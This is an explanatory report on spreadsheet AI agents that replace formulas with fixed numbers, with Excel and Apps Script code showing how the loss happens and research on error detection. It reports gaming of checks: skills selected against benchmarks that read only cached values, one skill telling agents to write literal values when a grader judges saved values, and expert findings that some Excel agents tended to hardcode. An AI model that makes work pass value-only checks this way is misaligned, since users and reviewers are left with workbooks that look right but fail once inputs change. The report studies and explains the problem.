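Many spreadsheet benchmarks score an agent by comparing the values in its workbook with those in a reference solution, so a correct hardcoded number scores as well as a correct formula. If the checker reads cached values without recalculating, a formula saved by openpyxl scores lower, because openpyxl doesn't store the formula's result and the checker reads the cell as empty.

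For skills, this cause is documented. Liu and colleagues started each model with a basic skill and used benchmark scores to select the revisions. These are the success rates on SpreadsheetBench's test tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Starting skill | Selected revised skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 39.9 | 68.7 |

The revised skills changed more than how agents filled cells, so making values appear can't account for the whole gain. GPT-5.5's new procedure, for example, also included inspecting the workbook first. But seeing failed attempts was essential to the gain. When GPT-5.5 revised its skill after seeing only successful ones, its score fell slightly, to 47.7.

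More attempts with the old skill didn't help much. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 repeated tries at each task and counted the task as solved if any try succeeded, but it solved only 54.8% of them. The agent rarely found the full procedure by chance. It learned the procedure from a checker that treated uncalculated formulas as empty cells.

In *SkillSpec*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a similar jump in scores from testing GPT-5.6 Sol on SpreadsheetBench with skills improved by several automatic methods. The model solved 36.8% of the tasks without a skill, between 36.8% and 40.4% with the skills from three of the methods, and between 79.3% and 82.5% with the skills from the others. The gap between the two groups suggests that one or two habits account for most of the improvement. Making values appear in the cells is an obvious candidate, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm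 it.

Under the skill in *MindMemOS*, the agent should compute literal values in Python and write those if someone will judge the workbook by its saved values. But when a user asks for a formula to be fixed, the agent must not silently replace it with a number just because a grader looks at cached values. That rule protects users who mention formulas, but not those who ask only for the totals.

A skill can also protect existing formulas while having the agent enter new results as plain numbers. *EfficientSkill* (2026), which searches for skills that use fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes), includes one that forbids saving a workbook loaded with only its values, since that would erase the formulas. But the same skill tells the agent to calculate in Python and write the results to cells, and it provides a function for writing many values at once. This approach may suit a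 search for skills that use fewer tokens, because an agent that enters a number doesn't need another step to calculate and check a formula, but that explanation is conjecture.

All of this evidence concerns skills, which are text that an agent reads. Training changes the model itself, and rewards for matching values may have trained models to write numbers instead of formulas, but this is only a conjecture. Yen and colleagues couldn't see inside the commercial harnesses they tested, so they couldn't determine why the products performed differently. The Excel agents' hardcoding might come from training, instructions or tools.

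A controlled experiment could separate the effect of training from other causes. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same spreadsheet tasks. The first would be rewarded for matching the reference values, and the second only if its values also matched after the checker changed an input and recalculated the workbook. If the first copy then hardcoded more cells on new tasks, with the same tools and instructions, the reward would be the cause.

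## How can it happen inside Excel or Google Sheets, where formulas do work?

An agent inside Excel or Google Sheets can write a formula and read the result a moment later, so it has less reason to distrust its formulas than an agent using openpyxl, and it won't mistake an uncalculated cell for a failed write. It can still overwrite formulas with fixed values, because both programs let code handle a cell's result separately from its formula.

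Code controls a running spreadsheet program through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the program accepts from other software. Excel has a JavaScript API for add-ins. Google Sheets has Apps Script, Google's scripting environment, and the Sheets API, which outside programs use over the web.

### Values and formulas in Excel

The Excel JavaScript API treats every cell or block of cells as a range. Microsoft lists a range's three core properties as values, formulas and format, and code can read or set each of them.

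In an example from Microsoft's *Set and get range values, text, or formulas*, a sheet lists the quantity and unit price of three foods, and a formula in the last column multiplies them. Code that reads the row for almonds gets a different last item depending on the property:

| Property | What the code gets for the almonds row |
|---|---|
| `values` | "Almonds", 2, 7.5, 15 |
| `formulas` | "Almonds", 2, 7.5, "=C3 * D3" |

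The `formulas` property returns a cell's formula if it has one and its plain value if it doesn't, so an agent can read a block through `formulas` and write it back without losing any formulas. If the agent reads the block through `values` and writes that back, it replaces each formula with its result, such as a multiplication with the number 15.

The formula is lost when an agent reads only a cell's result, such as 15, and so has no formula to write back. Writing to the `values` property doesn't itself cause the loss, because Excel treats text assigned to it as a formula if the text begins with an equals sign, according to Microsoft's *Excel.Range class*.

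The API can also copy cells without passing their contents through the agent's code. The `copyFrom` command, described in Microsoft's *Cut, copy, and paste ranges using the Excel JavaScript API*, keeps formulas by default. With the copy type `Excel.RangeCopyType.values`, it copies only their results.

### Values and formulas in Google Sheets

In Apps Script, `getValues` reads a block of cells and `setValues` writes to one. The Better Sheets tutorial *What is getValues in Google Sheets Apps Script?* explains that `getValues` returns calculated results and that a script needs `getFormulas` to get the formulas.

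Neither command returns a complete copy of a block that mixes formulas with typed data. The single-cell version, `getFormula`, returns an empty string for a cell without a formula, according to Google's *Class Range*. A script that needs both typed data and formulas has to read the block twice and combine the results, whereas Excel's `formulas` property returns both in one read.

The Sheets API uses a single read command with an option for what to return. Google illustrates the choices with a sheet in which A1 contains 1.23 and A2 contains the formula `=A1`, formatted as currency:

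| Option | What the API returns for A2 |
|---|---|
| `FORMATTED_VALUE` | "$1.23" |
| `UNFORMATTED_VALUE` | 1.23 |
| `FORMULA` | "=A1" |

The default is `FORMATTED_VALUE`, according to Google's *ValueRenderOptionEnum*, so an agent has to ask for formulas explicitly.

Google says the write option `USER_ENTERED` makes Sheets interpret input as if someone had typed it, so "=1+2" becomes a formula and "$100.15" becomes a number in currency format. If an agent reads A2 with the default read option and writes the result back with `USER_ENTERED`, Sheets turns "$1.23" into a number that looks the same as before but no longer depends on A1.

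The default can also make the number slightly wrong. Suppose a formula gives 1932.322 in a cell that displays two decimal places. The agent would read 1932.32 and write that back, losing the last digit along with the formula.

### One corrected column, ten lost formulas

An agent can lose formulas this way during an edit that involves no arithmetic. Suppose a sheet lists sales in ten towns, with the price, 20, in cell F1. Some of the town names have stray spaces after them, and a user asks an agent to remove the spaces.

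| Row | A: Town | B: Units | C: Revenue | C on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Leeds " | 120 | =B2*$F$1 | 2,400 |
| 3 | "York" | 80 | =B3*$F$1 | 1,600 |
| 4 to 10 | seven more towns | 710 in all | the same formula for each row | 14,200 in all |
| 11 | "Hull " | 90 | =B11*$F$1 | 1,800 |
| 12 | "Total" | =SUM(B2:B11) | =SUM(C2:C11) | 20,000 |

The dollar signs keep the reference to F1 fixed when someone copies the formula down the column. In Excel, the agent might run this code:

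```js
await Excel.run(async (context) => {
  const sheet = context.workbook.worksheets.getActiveWorksheet();
  const block = sheet.getRange("A2:C11");
  block.load("values");
  await context.sync();

  const rows = block.values;
  for (const row of rows) {
    row[0] = row[0].trim();      // removes the stray spaces
  }
  block.values = rows;           // writes all 30 cells
  await context.sync();
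});
```

The loop changes only the town names, but the assignment to `block.values` writes all three columns. This rewrites column B with the same numbers, which does no harm, but it replaces the ten formulas in column C with numbers.

The Apps Script version is shorter and has the same effect:

```js
const block = SpreadsheetApp.getActiveSheet().getRange("A2:C11");
const rows = block.getValues();
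rows.forEach(row => { row[0] = row[0].trim(); });
block.setValues(rows);
```

The totals in row 12 keep their formulas because they are outside the block. If the user corrects York's units from 80 to 90, total units rise to 1,010, but total revenue stays at 20,000 instead of rising to 20,200. If the user then raises the price to 25, total revenue is still 20,000 instead of 25,250.

The agent could have avoided this by reading and writing only the column it meant to change. In Excel, these lines would replace the ones from `const block` to the end of the function:

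```js
  const towns = sheet.getRange("A2:A11");
  towns.load("values");
  await context.sync();

  towns.values = towns.values.map(([town]) => [town.trim()]);
  await context.sync();
```

In Apps Script, changing `"A2:C11"` to `"A2:A11"` is enough. The narrower write is safe here because column A contains only typed text. If a formula looked up some of the town names on another sheet, the agent would need to leave those cells out too.

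Some interfaces also let an agent write a whole block while skipping particular cells. In the Sheets API, a null (a programming language's marker for "no value") leaves the existing cell unchanged, while an empty string clears it, according to Google's *REST Resource*. An agent could therefore keep columns B and C intact by sending two nulls after each corrected town name, but sending two empty strings instead would erase them.

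Microsoft Graph, a web service that lets programs edit Excel workbooks, follows the same rule for nulls, according to Microsoft. A code sample in *Excel.Range class* also relies on this rule. The sample writes labels and dates into a block of six cells, then writes a formula into one of them by assigning an array with five nulls to `formulas`. The nulls keep this second write from erasing the labels and dates.

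### Why a script would write the whole block

Programmers may write a block of 30 cells to correct a few names because every exchange between a script and the spreadsheet takes time. Google's *Best Practices* recommends reading all the data into an array with one command, working on the array and writing the data out with another. In Google's example, a script that colours 10,000 cells one at a time takes about 70 seconds, while one that sets all the colours together takes 1 second.

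Writing an array back to a range can erase formulas when the array contains values, though not when it contains only cell colours. Tutorials apply this approach to values. Better Sheets' *What is setValues in Google Sheets Apps Script?*, for example, recommends reading with `getValues`, processing each item in a loop and writing the results back in a single `setValues` call when possible.

A mail-merge script in a tutorial on hawksey.info emails the people listed in a sheet and records the outcome for each in one column. It then writes every row below the header back to the sheet. If the owner had added a column of formulas, the script would replace them with their results the first time it ran. The tutorial presents reading and writing the data only once as the key design feature, partly because Google limits how long scripts can run.

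Dal Soler (2022), in *Get formula not only values*, described a similar loss on a forum for Apps Script users. He complained that reading a row of 159 cells with `getValues` deleted all the formulas in the range. Reading can't delete anything, so a later line in his script presumably wrote the values back to the row. Another user suggested `getFormulas`, which would have returned the formulas but not the typed data in the same row.

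Google's advice can also lead to write-back. *Best Practices* warns that VLOOKUP, a function that finds a value in a table, can be slow on large datasets, and suggests Apps Script as one way to speed up such lookups. If a script does the lookups in memory and writes the answers into the sheet, those values stay fixed until someone runs the script again. Losing live updates may be worth the extra speed on a sheet with hundreds of thousands of rows, but an agent that did the same on a sheet with ten rows would save almost no time.

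Agents that write code may well have learned the block pattern from examples like these, but this is conjecture. A log of the agent's commands could confirm it by showing that the agent read a range as values and then wrote the same range back.

### Paste as values

People also remove formulas on purpose, by copying cells and pasting only their results. This is paste as values, and spreadsheet users have long taught it to one another as the solution to several problems:

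- **Breaking links.** A sheet copied into a new workbook may contain formulas that refer to other sheets in the old one. Pasting values lets the copy stand alone.
- **Sorting.** Suppose each row of a monthly table subtracts the previous month's revenue, with formulas such as `=C3-C2`. After someone sorts the table by size, each formula subtracts whichever row is now above it.
- **Removing duplicates.** Deleting repeated rows can change or break formulas that refer to neighbouring rows.
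- **Stopping numbers from moving.** A random number changes whenever the program recalculates it, and a formula that uses today's date gives a different answer tomorrow. People paste values to keep the result they have.

All of these reasons are sound in the right sheet. Many recipes also leave the original formulas untouched because they put the values somewhere else. A sample script in Microsoft's *ExcelScript.RangeCopyType enum* copies the values from the current worksheet to a new one. bulldo-gs' *Copy values only without formulas in Google Sheets* has a script that copies the "SalesData" range to an "Archive" sheet, where the figures presumably should stay fixed.

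The bulldo-gs page gives two ways to make the copy: a copy command with a `PASTE_VALUES` option, or `getValues` followed by `setValues`. So programmers learn `getValues` and `setValues` both as a fast way to edit a sheet and as a way to strip out its formulas. The original formulas keep working if the script writes to the archive, but they are lost if it writes back to the range it just read.

An agent can apply a rule without checking whether the reason for it holds. Suppose a user asks for the ten towns in order of revenue. An agent that has learned to paste values before sorting would replace the formulas in C2:C11 with numbers and then sort the rows. The order would be correct, but the replacement would be unnecessary, because each formula refers only to the units in its own row and the price in F1, and so would still have worked after the sort. As in the block example, changing the price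 would no longer change the revenue.

An ambiguous request can also lead an agent to paste values where it should keep formulas. "Make a clean copy of this table for the board" could mean a snapshot of this month's figures or a tidier version of a table that someone will update next month. Pasting as values works for the snapshot, but it would remove the formulas needed for next month's update.

### What the makers state about their agents

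These interfaces show how an agent could overwrite formulas, but not which commands a particular product uses. Microsoft has described the design of its agent, Copilot in Excel, in some detail. Microsoft says it first marketed the editing feature as "Agent Mode" and later renamed it editing with Copilot.

tmobrien (2025), in *Building Agent Mode in Excel*, a post on Microsoft's Excel blog, describes an agent that plans a task, writes and runs code to carry it out, and evaluates the result. With the user's request, the agent receives a compact summary of the workbook, which includes its layout, its values and a map of how its formulas depend on other cells. It can request more detail as it works. In Microsoft's testing environment, the agent edited workbooks through Excel's APIs from JavaScript.

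tmobrien says the agent carries out all computations on the grid "rather than hardcoding values", so that users can trace the formulas. If the product works this way, it avoids write-back. But correcting a town name isn't a computation, so the claim doesn't cover the town names. An agent could do all its arithmetic in formulas and still erase ten formulas by writing back a block. The dependency map should help it detect that column C contains formulas, but the post doesn't specify whether its code reads blocks through `values` or `formulas`.

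The post also reports that the agent completed 57.2% of the 912 tasks in SpreadsheetBench. That score doesn't test the claim about hardcoding, because the benchmark compares values rather than formulas.

According to Microsoft's help page, Copilot uses Excel's built-in features and edits the open workbook directly, but it can do so only when Excel is set to calculate automatically. Users can undo its changes or go back to an earlier version of the file, so they can recover a lost formula if they notice the loss.

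Microsoft says users with certain subscriptions can choose between Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models for editing in Copilot, and that any code runs through Copilot's existing tools. Claude in Copilot may therefore edit a sheet differently from Claude in Excel, Anthropic's own product, even if the underlying model is the same, so finding hardcoded values in one product doesn't show that the other produces them.

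Anthropic's spreadsheet skill requires agents that edit workbook files to use formulas instead of results calculated in Python, but it doesn't show which commands Claude in Excel uses. Similarly, Google's *Best Practices* is advice for people who write scripts and doesn't describe how Google's own AI assistant edits a sheet.

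## Why does the sheet look right until an input changes?

A correct hardcoded value matches the result of the formula it replaced, but only for the inputs in the workbook when the value was entered. If those inputs change, the value may be wrong, and you can calculate the size of the error with simple algebra.

Let x stand for all of a workbook's inputs, such as the price, units, cost ratio and tax rate in the profit example. Let f(x) be the result of one cell's formula, and let x₀ be the inputs at the time of the edit. The agent replaces the formula with the number c = f(x₀). If someone later changes the inputs to x, the cell still displays c instead of f(x), so its error is c − f(x).

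At x₀, the input values when the formula was replaced, the hardcoded number equals the formula's result. Cells that depend on it therefore compute the same results as before, and every total, ratio and chart matches the intact workbook. Nobody can find the replacement by checking displayed values at x₀, however many cells they check. They have to inspect the cells' contents or change an input.

Automatic checks can also miss a hardcoded value. Many spreadsheet errors are "silent", as tmobrien puts it, because a formula with a subtle mistake still returns a value. Microsoft's agent therefore writes small tests of the expected outcome before it carries out a step, and these can catch a wrong formula. But a test that expects a net profit of 6,000 passes whether B11 contains the formula or the number 6000. A benchmark that scores only values also gives both versions the same score.

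Blayney, who taught accounting students, used a marking program that tried each student's formula on a second set of data and marked it wrong if it contained typed-in values that should have been cell references. Students complained that their answers were correct for the data they had been given. They were, but the program was testing whether the formulas still worked when the data changed.

### The profit workbook under new inputs

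Suppose an agent replaces the cost formula in B8, `=B7*B4`, with the number 12000 and leaves the other four formulas alone. A user then changes one input at a time, restoring the original inputs before each new change.

| Change | Correct cost | Error in B8 | Correct net profit | Net profit displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Price rises to 25 | 15,000 | −3,000 | 7,500 | 9,750 |
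| Cost ratio rises to 70% | 14,000 | −2,000 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Tax rate rises to 30% | 12,000 | 0 | 5,600 | 5,600 |

When the price rises to 25, revenue rises to 25,000 and cost should rise to 15,000. But B8 still holds the hardcoded 12,000, so profit is 3,000 too high. The tax formula takes a quarter of that excess, so net profit is 2,250 too high.

When the cost ratio rises, net profit doesn't change, because the cost ratio affected the other figures only through B8, which no longer references it.

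Changing the tax rate doesn't reveal the fault, because cost doesn't depend on the tax rate. The correct cost is still 12,000, and the tax and net profit formulas still work. A user who tried only this change would have good reason to think the workbook was fine.

The error can lead to a wrong decision even though every figure looks reasonable. Suppose the owner needs a net profit of 9,000 and raises the price in B2 until B11 reaches it. In the damaged workbook, B11 reaches 9,000 at a price of 24. The correct price is 30, and at 24 the business would make only 7,200.

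Changing several inputs together can hide the fault again. If the price rises to 25 but units fall to 800, revenue is still 20,000 and the correct cost is still 12,000, so the workbook is right. If units fall only to 900, the error in cost is −1,500, half the error from the price change alone. People often test a higher price together with lower sales because they expect a price rise to reduce sales, and the two changes partly cancel.

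### When some formulas still work

Now suppose the agent has replaced all five formulas with numbers. Revenue, cost, profit, tax and net profit stay at 20,000, 12,000, 8,000, 2,000 and 6,000 whatever the user enters at the top. Anyone who changes the price and watches the results will notice on the first try. They might suspect that Excel is set to manual calculation, but recalculating won't change anything, and clicking any of the five cells will show a number instead of a formula.

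In the partly hardcoded workbook, the same price increase raises revenue, profit, tax and net profit, as the user expects, but leaves cost unchanged. To notice the fault, the user has to see that one number out of five didn't change and know that it should have, even though some costs, such as rent, don't change with sales.

In this example, the partly hardcoded workbook also has the larger error. At a price of 25, its net profit is too high by 2,250, while the wholly hardcoded workbook's is too low by 1,500. Because the cost is hardcoded in the partly hardcoded workbook, each increase of 1 in the price adds 750 to net profit instead of 300.

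How soon a user notices depends on which input they change first. Changing the cost ratio would expose the partly hardcoded workbook immediately, because no figure would change. But in a large model with dozens of inputs, most changes reach the final result by several routes, and a single hardcoded cell blocks only some of them, so the result still changes, but by the wrong amount.

### Totals and balance checks

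Careful builders of spreadsheets often add a cell that tests whether the figures agree with each other. In the profit workbook, cost, tax and net profit should together account for all of the revenue, so a check cell could contain this formula, which should always give 0:

```text
=B7-(B8+B10+B11)
```

When the price is 25 and cost is hardcoded at 12,000, the check computes 25,000 − (12,000 + 3,250 + 9,750), which is 0. It passes because profit is calculated from the same wrong cost, so tax and net profit always add up to revenue minus whatever number is in B8.

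The check does catch a hardcoded value in some other cells. If the agent had hardcoded profit in B9 at 8,000 instead, raising the price to 25 would correctly raise cost to 15,000, but tax and net profit would stay at 2,000 and 6,000. Those three add up to 23,000, and revenue would be 25,000, so the check would show 2,000. But if the agent had hardcoded all five results, the check would show 0 at any price, because cost, tax and net profit would stay at 12,000, 2,000 and 6,000, which add up to the hardcoded revenue of 20,000.

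A balance check can also miss the error. It tests whether a company's assets equal its debts plus its owners' share. If a hardcoded profit feeds both the cash on one side and the owners' share on the other, both sides are wrong by the same amount and the sheet still balances.

The revenue total in the list of ten towns has this weakness too, because adding up the column doesn't test whether it still depends on the price.

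To catch a hardcoded value, a check has to recalculate the figure from the inputs. For cost, the check could be `=B2*B3*B4-B8`. Even that formula returns 0 at the original inputs, and it returns a nonzero result only after someone changes the price, the units or the cost ratio.

### What Excel's error checking flags

Excel's background checker marks suspect cells with a small triangle in the top-left corner. According to Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel*, users can turn each of its rules on or off, and the rules can find common mistakes but don't guarantee an error-free sheet.

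Most of the rules check formulas for problems, such as returning an error, referring to an empty cell or leaving out part of the adjacent range. Two rules could catch a hardcoded value by comparing a cell with its neighbours.

One Excel rule marks a formula that doesn't match the pattern of the formulas near it. In Microsoft's example, three of four adjacent formulas each add up their own row, and Excel marks the fourth because it adds up row 10 instead of row 4. According to Microsoft's documentation for Excel's programming interface, the check works only if consistent formulas lie on both sides of the odd one, either to the left and right or above and below.

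The other rule covers Excel tables, which are blocks of cells that a user has converted with Excel's table feature. A table column can have a single formula that applies to every row. Excel treats a cell in such a column as an exception if it contains a different formula or if someone types or copies other data into it.

Take the revenue for York in C3, where the formula should be `=B3*$F$1`. Going by Microsoft's wording, the two rules would treat a damaged C3 like this:

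| What C3 contains | In ordinary cells | In an Excel table |
|---|---|---|
| `=B3*20` | Marked, because C2 and C4 follow a different pattern | Marked |
| `1600` | No rule covers it | Marked |

Excel's rule compares only formulas, so in ordinary cells it can find a constant embedded in a formula but apparently not a number, such as 1600, that has replaced the whole formula, even though the replacement does more damage.

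Excel can miss even the embedded constant. In the first town's row, there is no revenue formula above it, and in the last town's row, the cell below is the total, so neither position meets the condition. If the agent wrote `*20` in all ten rows, the formulas would all match. In the profit workbook, the five formulas are all different, so they form no pattern, and Excel would mark neither `12000` in B8 nor `=B9*0.25` in B10.

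Tables also let the user recover the formula through a menu on the marked cell, where Microsoft describes an option called "Restore to Calculated Column Formula". Excel still has a copy of the column's formula, so the user doesn't need an older file. The same menu lets the user ignore the mark or turn the rule off for good. But if an agent filled the column with numbers from the beginning, Excel has no formula to compare the cells with or restore.

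Replacing formulas can even reduce the number of Excel's error-checking triangles, because rules about formulas can't apply to cells that no longer contain any. A workbook saved after a value-only load may therefore look cleaner than it did before. Microsoft notes that Excel doesn't mark an error value that someone enters directly into a cell. If an agent pasted values over a formula that returned `#DIV/0!`, the error would probably stay on the screen but lose its triangle.

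Some users may not have the checker at all. Microsoft's *Use error checking to detect errors in formulas* says that people who use Excel in a browser need the desktop program for these rules. The page may be out of date, since it calls the browser version by an older name, Excel Online. tmobrien's post from September 2025 says that the preview of Microsoft's own agent worked in Excel on the web, with the desktop version to follow. If the page is still correct, the agent's first users did not have the checker.

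Excel's "Go To Special" command can help find the number in B8. With the option for formulas, it selects every formula cell on a sheet, so in the damaged workbook it would select B7, B9, B10 and B11 and skip B8. But it doesn't show whether B8 should have a formula, and one gap is hard to see when hundreds of cells are selected.

### Hardcoded numbers in working spreadsheets

People also leave fixed numbers in the wrong places. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) counted these in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, an audit of 50 spreadsheets, most in real use. The spreadsheets came from consulting companies, a bank, a college, a large energy company, a state agency and several websites, among other sources. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years of Excel experience and about ten hours of training. They ran two checking programs on each workbook, reviewed the remaining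 formulas themselves and tried different inputs.

They found 483 errors, which affected 4,855 of the 270,722 formula cells, or about 1.8%. Hard-coding was the most common type. Powell and colleagues then went back over the errors and separated those that gave a wrong result from those that were only poor practice:

| Type of error | Wrong result | Poor practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | 31 | 151 |
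| Reference to the wrong cell | 137 | 22 |
| Wrong logic | 89 | 17 |
| All others | 24 | 12 |

Hard-coding was the only one of the three main error types that usually left the result correct. The number was still right in 83% of hard-coding cases when the auditors looked, while 86% of wrong references had already produced a wrong result. In one case where hard-coding did produce a wrong result, the inputs gave inflation as 4% but a formula used 3.5%. That could happen if the two figures once agreed and someone later updated only the input.

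In these counts, "hard-coding" means a constant embedded in a formula. Powell and colleagues didn't count formulas that someone had replaced entirely, so their audit can't show whether overwriting is rare or common. They class overwriting as an error in how people use a spreadsheet, and think it would be difficult or impossible to detect from the spreadsheet alone. Panko noticed the same gap in an earlier version of their classification, which had no category for a formula overwritten with a constant even though the spreadsheets behind it had been in use for some time. He also expected these errors to build up while a spreadsheet is in use, after its builders have finished testing it.

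Blayney, by contrast, says that a formula overwritten with data is straightforward to identify, and that the auditing programs he examined can do it. I think the two views differ because each assumes a different kind of sheet.

Spreadsheet Professional, one of the programs in the audit, can draw a map of a sheet that marks every cell as a label, a number or a formula and shows which formulas are copies. In the list of towns, a number in C3 would stand out on the map because it would interrupt nine copies of the same formula. In the profit workbook, a number in B8 would sit between two unrelated formulas and could just as well be a cost that someone typed in on purpose. If an agent has overwritten the whole revenue column, the map shows ten numbers in a row, so none of them stands out.

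*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008), a second study, measured how much errors matter. The researchers asked five organisations for five spreadsheets each. Two researchers independently audited each spreadsheet, then discussed every suspected error with the spreadsheet's builder. The builders confirmed 117 errors. The researchers corrected these and recorded how much an important result changed.

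Of the 117 corrections, 47 did not change any result. Often the formula had referred to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. The other 70 changed a result, in one case by more than $100 million.

A hardcoded value that is correct for the current inputs would always be classed as having no impact. If someone puts `=B7*B4` back into B8 without changing the inputs, net profit stays at 6,000. The method measures the error at x₀, where the hardcoded value equals the formula's result, so "no impact" in a study like this doesn't mean that an error is harmless. Powell and colleagues mostly left hard-coding out of this second study because they thought it unlikely to be an outright error.

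Some of the builders reasoned similarly, accepting a formula they knew "wasn't quite right" because it gave the right answer. That may be sensible for a sheet nobody will use again, but the formula can give a wrong answer once the two cells hold different values.

### How many errors people find

People asked to search a spreadsheet for errors usually find a little over half of them. Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993), in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, gave 30 accountants and 30 business students six small spreadsheets with up to two planted errors in each. The errors were simple and conspicuous, but participants found about 55% of them on average.

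In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students look for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet and took care to keep them from rushing. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then went through the spreadsheet again in groups of three and found 83%. The groups found no new errors, so the improvement came from combining what their members had individually found. The 63% seems typical, since Aurigemma and Panko (2014) cite the same figure for eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*.

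*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used errors that students had made by accident while building a two-year income forecast, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The 44 spreadsheets analysed contained 97 such errors. Each inspector received one spreadsheet and was warned that it might or might not be correct. The inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%.

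The same study tested Excel's error checking and the automatic flags in Spreadsheet Professional. Five students, who already knew where the errors were, judged whether each program had flagged each error in a way that would help an inspector. They recorded five useful flags out of a possible 970 (97 errors, five students and two programs).

That result counts less against the programs than it seems to, because most of the 97 errors came from a wrong idea about the calculation, which a program can't detect from the cells. The students also didn't use the maps in Spreadsheet Professional. Aurigemma and Panko report that in the first 50 audits by Powell's team, maps led to 43% of the errors found, and reading the formulas led to only 17.8%. But the auditors used the programs first, so reading the formulas could only reveal errors they hadn't already found.

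Aurigemma and Panko describe a 2004 thesis by Warren Anderson that tested an error similar to the ones in this report. Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to 65 people with an average of almost seven years' experience. One error was the number 25 in place of a reference to cell C25. Fifty-five percent of the participants found it, and eleven auditing programs averaged 36% on the same error.

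### Reviewing an agent's edits

These figures don't transfer directly to people who review an agent's work. Aurigemma and Panko counted only errors that made a value wrong, so their inspectors could sometimes start from a value that looked odd. A hardcoded value that is correct doesn't look odd. A reviewer who compares values with an expected answer won't find any of these hardcoded values, and neither will a second reviewer who does the same.

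A reviewer who clicks through the cells is much more likely to notice a hardcoded value, because a bare 12000 in the formula bar is easy to recognise. None of these experiments measured how often people notice that a correct number has replaced a formula. Anderson's 55% is probably the closest figure, but his participants knew they were looking for errors. Someone who receives a workbook from an agent may only check that the answer is there.

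Careful reading also takes time. Research on inspecting program code, which Aurigemma and Panko use as a guide, suggests that people can check 100 to 200 lines an hour before they start to miss many more errors. At that pace, checking the 6,001 formulas that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in one of Yen and colleagues' tasks would take 30 to 60 hours. The review would actually be faster, since a reviewer can check a column of copied formulas together, but it would still take far longer than most people spend on a file they asked an agent to produce to save time.

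Powell's auditors saw only the finished spreadsheets, but the owner of an edited workbook may still have the original. Comparing the two files cell by cell will then show that B8 used to contain `=B7*B4`. This doesn't help with a workbook that an agent built from scratch.

Without such a comparison, the fault can stay in the workbook for a long time. Blayney expected the risk from hardcoded values to grow as builders forget which values they typed in, or as other people take over the model. His example is a 7.5% sales tax rate that someone types into formulas because it seems unlikely to change. He hadn't yet tested this prediction, but it is plausible, and it applies even more to an agent's edits, because the agent's user may never have known about the hardcoded value, while a person who types one in knows about it for at least a while.

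## How often do agents do this?

Some agents that build financial workbooks hardcode values often enough for expert reviewers to call it a tendency. The tests don't support a general estimate of how often this happens, though, and most of them cover agents that entered a value where they should have written a formula. The evidence that agents overwrite existing formulas consists mainly of a few reported cases.

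Whether a test detects hardcoded values depends on how it checks the finished workbook. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a request for total revenue by region. An agent could respond with a pivot table (a summary that Excel builds from a block of data), a formula or typed-in values, and all three could display the same totals. A test that compares only the totals can't distinguish between them.

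### Building financial workbooks

The most detailed evidence comes from MBABench, in which Yen and colleagues gave more than 18 agents about 200 finance tasks from two financial modelling competitions and a training course. In a typical task, the agent receives a scenario and a list of assumptions and must return a complete workbook. The median reference solution uses 933 spreadsheet functions, compared with 10 in SpreadsheetBench.

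MBABench grades accuracy, formulas and formatting, and one of its formula criteria covers hardcoded values. This criterion is broad enough to include constants embedded in formulas. In one workbook it also applied to timeline headings, because the agent had typed in the years and months instead of calculating them from the model's start date.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, grades the agent's workbook. It receives the workbook, the criteria and the reference solution, then gives a pass or fail on each criterion and lists the cells at fault. Yen and colleagues compared its grades with 408 expert annotations and found an accuracy of 0.92. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to passes and failures, was 0.88.

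The 408 annotations cover 17 criteria on 24 workbooks, so only 24 annotations concern hardcoding. The judge agreed with the experts on 21 of those. All three disagreements were about workbooks from the Excel products, which the experts said tended to hardcode. In a separate test, the researchers planted hardcoded values in five reference solutions, and the judge caught all five. The judge is accurate enough to identify a common habit, but the sample is too small to measure a small difference between two products.

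Experts who inspected the workbooks reported that Claude in Excel, ChatGPT in Excel and ChatGPT Pro, which works through a web page, tended to type in values instead of writing formulas. This surprised them because the two Excel products were made for spreadsheets but produced worse workbooks than Claude on the web.

Here is what they found about each agent's formulas, with the model behind it where they name one:

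| Agent | Model | Findings on formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Excel | Not named | Tended to hardcode, especially on harder tasks, but its formulas were generally stable |
| ChatGPT in Excel | Not named | Tended to hardcode, especially on harder tasks |
| ChatGPT Pro | Not named | Tended to hardcode, in one case on an easy task |
| Claude on the web | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hardcoded the results of one simulation of over 1,000 rows |
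| In-house agent | GPT-5.4 | Entered plain numbers in 24.7% of answer-sheet cells |
| In-house agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrote 665 formulas per task on average |
| In-house agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Wrote 514 formulas per task on average |
| In-house agent | Grok 4.20 | Wrote no formulas at all on 12 of 206 tasks |
| In-house agent | Kimi K2.5 | Wrote no formulas at all on 39 of 206 tasks |

For the web and Excel products, the researchers chose the best model and the highest thinking setting then available. They cite the product pages for both Excel add-ins as of 1 May 2026. The companies may well have changed the models or instructions since then, so the findings describe the products as they were in spring 2026 and may not apply to the current versions.

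The revised paper also includes newer agents built on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned the highest overall scores. These agents may hardcode less than the Excel products did, but their higher scores aren't enough to show it, because the overall score combines hardcoding with accuracy, layout and font choice. The notes on individual agents don't cover the newer ones.

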